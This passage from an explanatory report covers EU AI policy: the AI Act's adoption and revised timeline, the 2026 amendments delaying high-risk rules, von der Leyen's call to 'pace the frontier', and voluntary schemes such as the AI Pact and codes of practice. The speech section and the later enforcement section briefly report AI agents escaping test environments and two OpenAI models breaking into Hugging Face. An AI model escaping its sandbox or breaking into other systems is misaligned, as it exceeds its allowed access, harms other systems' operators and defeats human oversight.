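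Other governments looked at the European model and chose differently, or failed to pass anything. Japan's law of May 2025 promotes AI and carries no penalties. Canada's government proposed duties for "high-impact" systems in 2022, but the bill lapsed in January 2025. The United States has no general federal law on AI. Colorado passed a law on high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and lending in May 2024, four days before the final vote on the AI Act, and the state then postponed that law. California's law of 2025 covers only developers of the most advanced models. China has continued to regulate one technology at a time.

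By 2026, a handful of countries had borrowed the idea of sorting AI by risk, but the two countries that build most of the leading models had not adopted anything like the Act as a whole. Even the Korean case is uncertain evidence of influence, since a legislature could decide on stricter rules for riskier uses without following the EU. These developments are consistent with von der Leyen's December wording, but not with the phrase "blueprint for the whole world".

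### From the deal to the Official Journal

The December agreement still needed formal votes. The ambassadors of the 27 member states endorsed it unanimously on 2 February 2024, although Germany and France, which had opposed the rules on foundation models in November, hesitated until the final days. Parliament's two lead committees approved it on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions.

The full Parliament approved the act on 13 March. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the result as 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. In the debate the evening before, many members praised what their negotiators had won in the 37-hour trilogue (Agence Europe, 2024). Lawyers and translators then had to check the text in the EU's 24 official languages, so the Council did not give its final approval until 21 May, by a unanimous vote.

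The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the law on 13 June. The Commission president does not sign laws of this kind. The EU published the text in its Official Journal on 12 July, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. In a post on X that day, von der Leyen, whom Parliament had re-elected two weeks earlier, called the Act a pioneering framework for innovative and safe AI and promised that it would support small companies and start-ups.

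Hardly anything changed for companies on the day the Act entered into force, because its duties bind only from their dates of application, which were spread over three years. The bans came first, after six months, because a company needs little time to stop doing something. Rules that require documentation, testing and new supervisory bodies came later. In 2026 the EU changed several of the dates. The table compares the original schedule with the current one, which Tristan Marcelin of Parliament's research service sets out in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026).

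| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models, supervisory bodies, most penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
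| Machine-readable marks on generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

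### The Commission's proposal to delay its own law

On 19 November 2025, less than sixteen months after the Act entered into force, von der Leyen's second Commission proposed to amend it. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) was one of a series of "omnibus" proposals that each simplify several EU laws at once. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, national leaders had called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, in response to reports by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta on the EU's economy.

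The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once it had confirmed that the necessary standards and guidance were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council instead fixed the start at those latest dates. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains other changes they made. Parliament secured the ban on "nudifier" apps, which undress people in photographs. The Commission had proposed no such ban. The Commission had wanted to make it easier for companies to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to check a system for bias. Parliament and the Council extended that permission to all AI systems and models but restored the condition that the data must be strictly necessary.

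Some duties became lighter. Companies must still take steps to teach their staff about AI, but they no longer have to ensure a "sufficient level" of knowledge. The high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to AI in industrial machinery, which will fall under separate safety requirements.

Parliament approved the law amending the AI Act on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. Of the members taking part, 65 per cent voted in favour, compared with 85 per cent for the original Act in 2024, before an election changed the membership. The Council approved the amending law on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

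The main argument for the delay was that the standards meant to help companies comply were not ready. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, such as accuracy and good data quality, and leaves the technical detail to European standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to decide for itself how accurate a system must be, and the authorities may disagree. Marcelin records that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for these texts in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first standard came out only in October 2026, and it covers only how a company manages quality. The Commission also missed its own deadline of February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

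This is a good reason for some delay, since it is hard to tell a small manufacturer to prove compliance when nobody has written down how. But the delay hurts the people the rules were meant to protect. Someone whom a program rejects for a job or a loan must wait sixteen months longer for the safeguards that von der Leyen had promised since 2020. South Korea's rules for similar systems took effect nearly two years before the EU's will. And because the EU's dates are fixed, manufacturers could again have to prove compliance without written standards if the remaining ones are late.

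Critics objected to the amendments for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the EU only gained time. She has a point, because most of the high-risk duties will be much the same when they finally apply. For that reason, Lewis Silkin advised companies to keep preparing. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory sees deregulation carried out together with the technology industry. His comment, in Soares and Jahangir (2026), *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*, was about a speech in which von der Leyen had just praised guardrails.

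### The call to "pace the frontier"

She gave that speech, the *State of the Union 2026 Address*, on 16 September. In it, she said that the Commission's twelve omnibus proposals were cutting administrative costs by about €17 billion a year, a figure that covers everything from farming to defence. She was far more alarmed about AI, warning of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of models that improve themselves. She also pointed to recent cases in which AI agents had escaped their test environments.

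Von der Leyen's remedy was to slow AI development. She said she would invite the main frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, to discuss how the EU could support the industry's efforts "to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, the phrase came from an essay published four days earlier by Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic. Amodei had urged rival labs to slow the growth of their models' abilities and let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that competition already gives labs a reason to build safely.

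Von der Leyen openly relied on the companies' own judgement. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained to Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric almost wholesale. The argument is also incomplete, because the developers were not all clear, as Zuckerberg's reply the day before had shown. A regulator that slows down at the industry's request would also have to decide what to do when the industry changes its mind.

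Vranken's charge that von der Leyen praised guardrails while weakening them fits the rules her Commission delayed, which concern uses such as hiring and lending. It fits less well with the duties for the most advanced models, which bear on the dangers she described. Those duties kept their dates, and the Commission had gained the power to enforce them with fines six weeks before the speech. At Bletchley Park in 2023 she had wanted binding rules as a backstop to self-regulation. She now had them and called the AI Act "a crucial piece" of the guardrails, but the new step she announced was a conversation. Stanciuc noted that she named neither a date nor the companies.

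Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that Members of Parliament were divided, and that sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are based outside Europe. The Act covers any model that a company puts on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and the Commission can require the company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous one. But the Act cannot stop an American company from training a more capable model in America and using it there, which the EU would need to do to control the pace of frontier development. Von der Leyen offered to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating models and on early warnings. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed her directness but told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still had no credible answer for a system that nobody could show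 to be under human control.

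## The AI Pact and other voluntary commitments

In the spring of 2023, millions of people were already using ChatGPT, but Parliament and the Council had not yet begun to negotiate over the AI Act. Even after a deal, companies would get a grace period before they had to comply. The law could take up to three years to apply in full, according to Liboreiro in *'We can't afford to wait'*. The Commission could not force anyone to comply in the meantime, so it asked companies to start early. The resulting scheme is called the AI Pact.

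### From Breton's idea to von der Leyen's promise

The AI Pact was Breton's idea. In May 2023 he met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, in Brussels and announced that they had agreed to work with all AI developers on a voluntary pact "ahead of the legal deadline". He wanted every major company, European or not, to take part. He told a parliamentary committee that companies could follow the "broad outlines" of the Act for the time being, and mentioned labels for AI systems. Google did not comment at first, so the early accounts of the agreement come from Breton.

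The day before Breton's announcement, Vestager described a separate plan for the EU and the United States to work on minimum standards for AI before any legislation entered into force, as Foo reported for Reuters.

Von der Leyen took up the idea four months later, in her State of the Union address of September 2023. She pointed to the United States, where seven large technology companies had agreed to voluntary rules, and said the Commission would try to get companies in Europe to follow the Act's principles voluntarily before it came into force. She did not mention Breton or name the Pact. She also wanted to combine such efforts into minimum global standards, which sounds more like Vestager's plan than Breton's.

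The Commission opened a call for interest that November. The call, *AI Pact*, offered companies help in understanding the Act, publicity for their pledges and "a first-mover advantage". On 9 December, von der Leyen said that around 100 companies were interested. *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law* (Kroet, 2024) cites a Commission spokesperson who said the number had risen from 550 to 700 by the day the Act entered into force. The article dates the figure of 550 to the launch of the call, but von der Leyen's figure a few weeks later was only about 100, so the 550 probably includes companies that replied in the following months.

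### What the companies promise

The Pact has two parts, which the Commission calls pillars. One is a network where companies, charities, academics and civil servants can attend webinars and exchange methods. The other is a set of pledges for organisations that develop or use AI systems.

The AI Office (2024) drafted the pledges and revised them after hearing from members of the network. Every signatory accepts three core pledges:

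- to adopt a strategy for governing AI, with a view to using more of it and complying with the Act later;
- to map, as far as feasible, the systems it makes or uses in areas that the Act treats as high-risk;
- to teach its staff about AI, taking into account what they already know and whom the systems will affect.

Companies can add any of 17 optional pledges, ten for developers and seven for users of AI. A developer can promise to keep logs that make a system's behaviour traceable, or to mark generated images so that software can detect them. An employer can promise to tell workers and their representatives when it introduces AI in the workplace.

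Companies promise only to make their "best efforts" to meet these pledges. A bank that mapped half of its credit-scoring programs and found the rest too difficult could still say it had kept its word. The pledges are not legally binding, so a company that plainly breaks one faces no penalty. Signatories agree only that the AI Office may publish their pledges and that they will report on the results after twelve months.

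This is less than von der Leyen had described in December 2023, when she said that companies would "implement key obligations of the Act" early. Two of the three core pledges do not correspond to a general obligation in the Act. The Act prescribes no particular form of internal governance, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), although developers of high-risk systems need a quality management system. A map of high-risk systems helps a company identify its duties, but the Act does not require one. The third pledge, staff training, corresponds to an obligation that became binding in February 2025, only four months after the first companies signed.

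The Pact also leaves out general-purpose models. Breton had proposed the Pact during the alarm over ChatGPT, and the Commission cited the spread of general-purpose AI as a reason for urgency in its call for interest. But the AI Office left the requirements for these models to codes of practice, according to a footnote to the pledges. OpenAI's pledges can therefore cover ChatGPT as a product but not its underlying model.

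### Who signed

The European Commission announced the first signatories on 25 September 2024 in *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024). There were 115, according to Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*. Breton had resigned days earlier. heise online's *Preparing for AI Act* called the Pact his flagship project and questioned whether the next Commission would care much about it.

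The signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Airbus, Porsche, SAP and the American data company Palantir. heise online found OpenAI's signature surprising because Sam Altman had warned loudly against overregulation. On the day Breton announced his plan in 2023, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. The company now said that the Pact's focus on AI literacy and governance suited its mission, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google among over 100 companies*.

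Apple, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral did not sign the Pact. Meta said it was concentrating on complying with the Act itself and might join later. Aleph Alpha did sign, although it had lobbied alongside Mistral against binding rules for their models. Eunews (2024) considered the missing names a bad sign for European standards. The Commission replied that the Pact was voluntary and helped companies plan work they would have to do anyway. The Commission's public list has since grown to more than 230 companies, but those four are still not on it.

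### What the signatories have done

The main published evidence comes from the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025), a summary of 105 reports that companies wrote about themselves. No one appears to have independently checked whether the companies kept their pledges.

The Commission said that all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the core pledges, but this does not show how many had finished a map or trained their staff. It also said that more than half had "gone beyond their commitments" by taking on measures such as human oversight. However, more than half of the first signatories had already chosen optional pledges when they signed, so the Commission may be counting promises rather than results.

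The number of reports is also a little low. The Commission explained that the remaining companies would report twelve months after joining, which accounts for the missing reports from newer members. But 115 companies had signed by September 2024, and their reports were due by the anniversary event in December 2025. At least ten of them seem to have missed the date, unless they had left the Pact.

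According to the reports, many companies adapted procedures they already had for data protection law, and larger ones shared tools with start-ups. Companies also complained about late standards and guidance and about overlaps with other laws. *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary* (Lam, 2026) describes similar concerns raised at the December event, which Lam attended for Jus Mundi, a legal technology company and signatory.

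The network's activity is better documented. It had 3,265 members by then, and its seven webinars had drawn more than 36,000 views. The Commission used questions from the webinars to write its public guidance on the Act, and companies that signed no pledges can use that guidance too.

### Two codes for the most advanced models

Von der Leyen had also supported a voluntary scheme for the models that the Pact leaves out. On 30 October 2023, she and the other G7 leaders endorsed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, including foundation models, which grew out of talks known as the Hiroshima process. Under the accompanying principles, developers should reduce risks, look for vulnerabilities and misuse, share information, report incidents and invest in cybersecurity. Von der Leyen urged developers to sign the code and put it into practice quickly, in a statement quoted in the European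 Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023).

It was hard to tell who had followed her advice. The G7 published the code without a list of signatories, according to Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct*, and left monitoring for later, according to TechRepublic's *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*. The Commission presented the code as a complement to the AI Act, and three days after its publication, at Bletchley Park, von der Leyen asked for binding rules to back up self-regulation.

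The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts finished in July 2025, is voluntary, but the duties in the Act bind companies whether or not they sign it. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright and safety. A company that does not sign must show compliance in another way. Anthropic and Mistral, which have not joined the Pact, signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

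The code is also more specific than the Pact. A signatory of the Pact promises an "AI governance strategy" and can decide for itself what that means. Under Commitment 8 of the code, a developer of a model with systemic risk must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements still need interpretation, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers companies a detailed checklist.

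| | AI Pact | G7 code of conduct | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| For whom | Anyone who develops or uses AI systems | Developers of advanced AI | Developers of general-purpose models |
| Public list of signatories | Yes | Not at launch | Yes |
| Binding duties behind it | Yes, but many apply only later | None in the code itself | Yes, since August 2025 |
| Legal risk for a company that ignores it | None until the duties apply | None | A fine, if it also breaks the Act |

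Industry groups found the code of practice too restrictive, while safety advocates thought its drafters had given in to the technology companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Benifei, who had negotiated the Act for Parliament, said developers had won important concessions and so had "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and began its checks on 24 August by sending developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected developers to have signed the code or found another way to meet its three chapters. Companies receive no such requests about the Pact.

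### Are such pledges worth having?

The best argument for the Pact is that it gives companies time to work out which of their AI systems the high-risk rules cover. A large company may use hundreds of systems without a list of them, and it cannot comply until it knows which ones are covered. If it starts two years early, the Commission also learns which parts of the law are unclear. Jean-Marc Leclerc, IBM's head of EU policy, made roughly this argument to Kroet when he called it "a good idea" to put procedures in place before the duties applied.

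One objection to voluntary commitments is that companies can easily sign them and then do little. There is some evidence for this from the American commitments that von der Leyen cited in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was 53 per cent. On the promise to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

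Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that scores zero on that promise has poor security, since it may have good reasons to keep the details secret. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. The Pact requires signatories to report, but the pledge text does not require anyone to verify what they write.

The news site heise online suggested that companies make such promises to avoid stricter rules. This explanation fits the Pact poorly at first, because the Act was already in force when they signed, but it fits better after 2025. Although the Pact was a scheme for early compliance, signatories told the Commission what compliance was costing them, and the Commission says that their feedback contributed to its Digital Omnibus, the proposal that delayed the high-risk rules. The missing standards were reason enough for some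 delay, so it might have happened without the Pact.

Governments have continued to seek voluntary commitments from AI companies. In September 2026, President Trump called a new agreement with technology executives "morally binding" and said they would "police themselves", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

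Binding duties can also be weak while nobody enforces them. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Act's rules on reporting serious incidents had applied to the most capable models for almost a year, but the AI Office could not yet fine anyone for ignoring them.

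### A bridge to a later date

Each pledge runs until the corresponding duty in the Act applies. When the first companies signed, pledges on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to last about 22 months, until August 2026. The EU then moved that date to December 2027, so they will now last 38 months. The companies did not have to sign anything new, and the pledge text requires only one report, after the first twelve months, so they do not have to report again.

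The delay to the high-risk duties makes the Pact more important than the Commission intended. Telling people that they are talking to a machine has been a legal duty since August 2026, so the pledge to do so is no longer needed. But until the high-risk duties apply, a company that uses hiring software may have promised, at most, to do its best to ensure human oversight, and only if it joined the Pact and chose that pledge.

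The delay also weakens the reason to sign the Pact. The Commission had offered signatories a first-mover advantage, but companies that prepared for August 2026 paid for the work sixteen months before their competitors had to. Some of that work may have been unnecessary, such as preparing industrial machinery for high-risk rules that no longer cover it directly.
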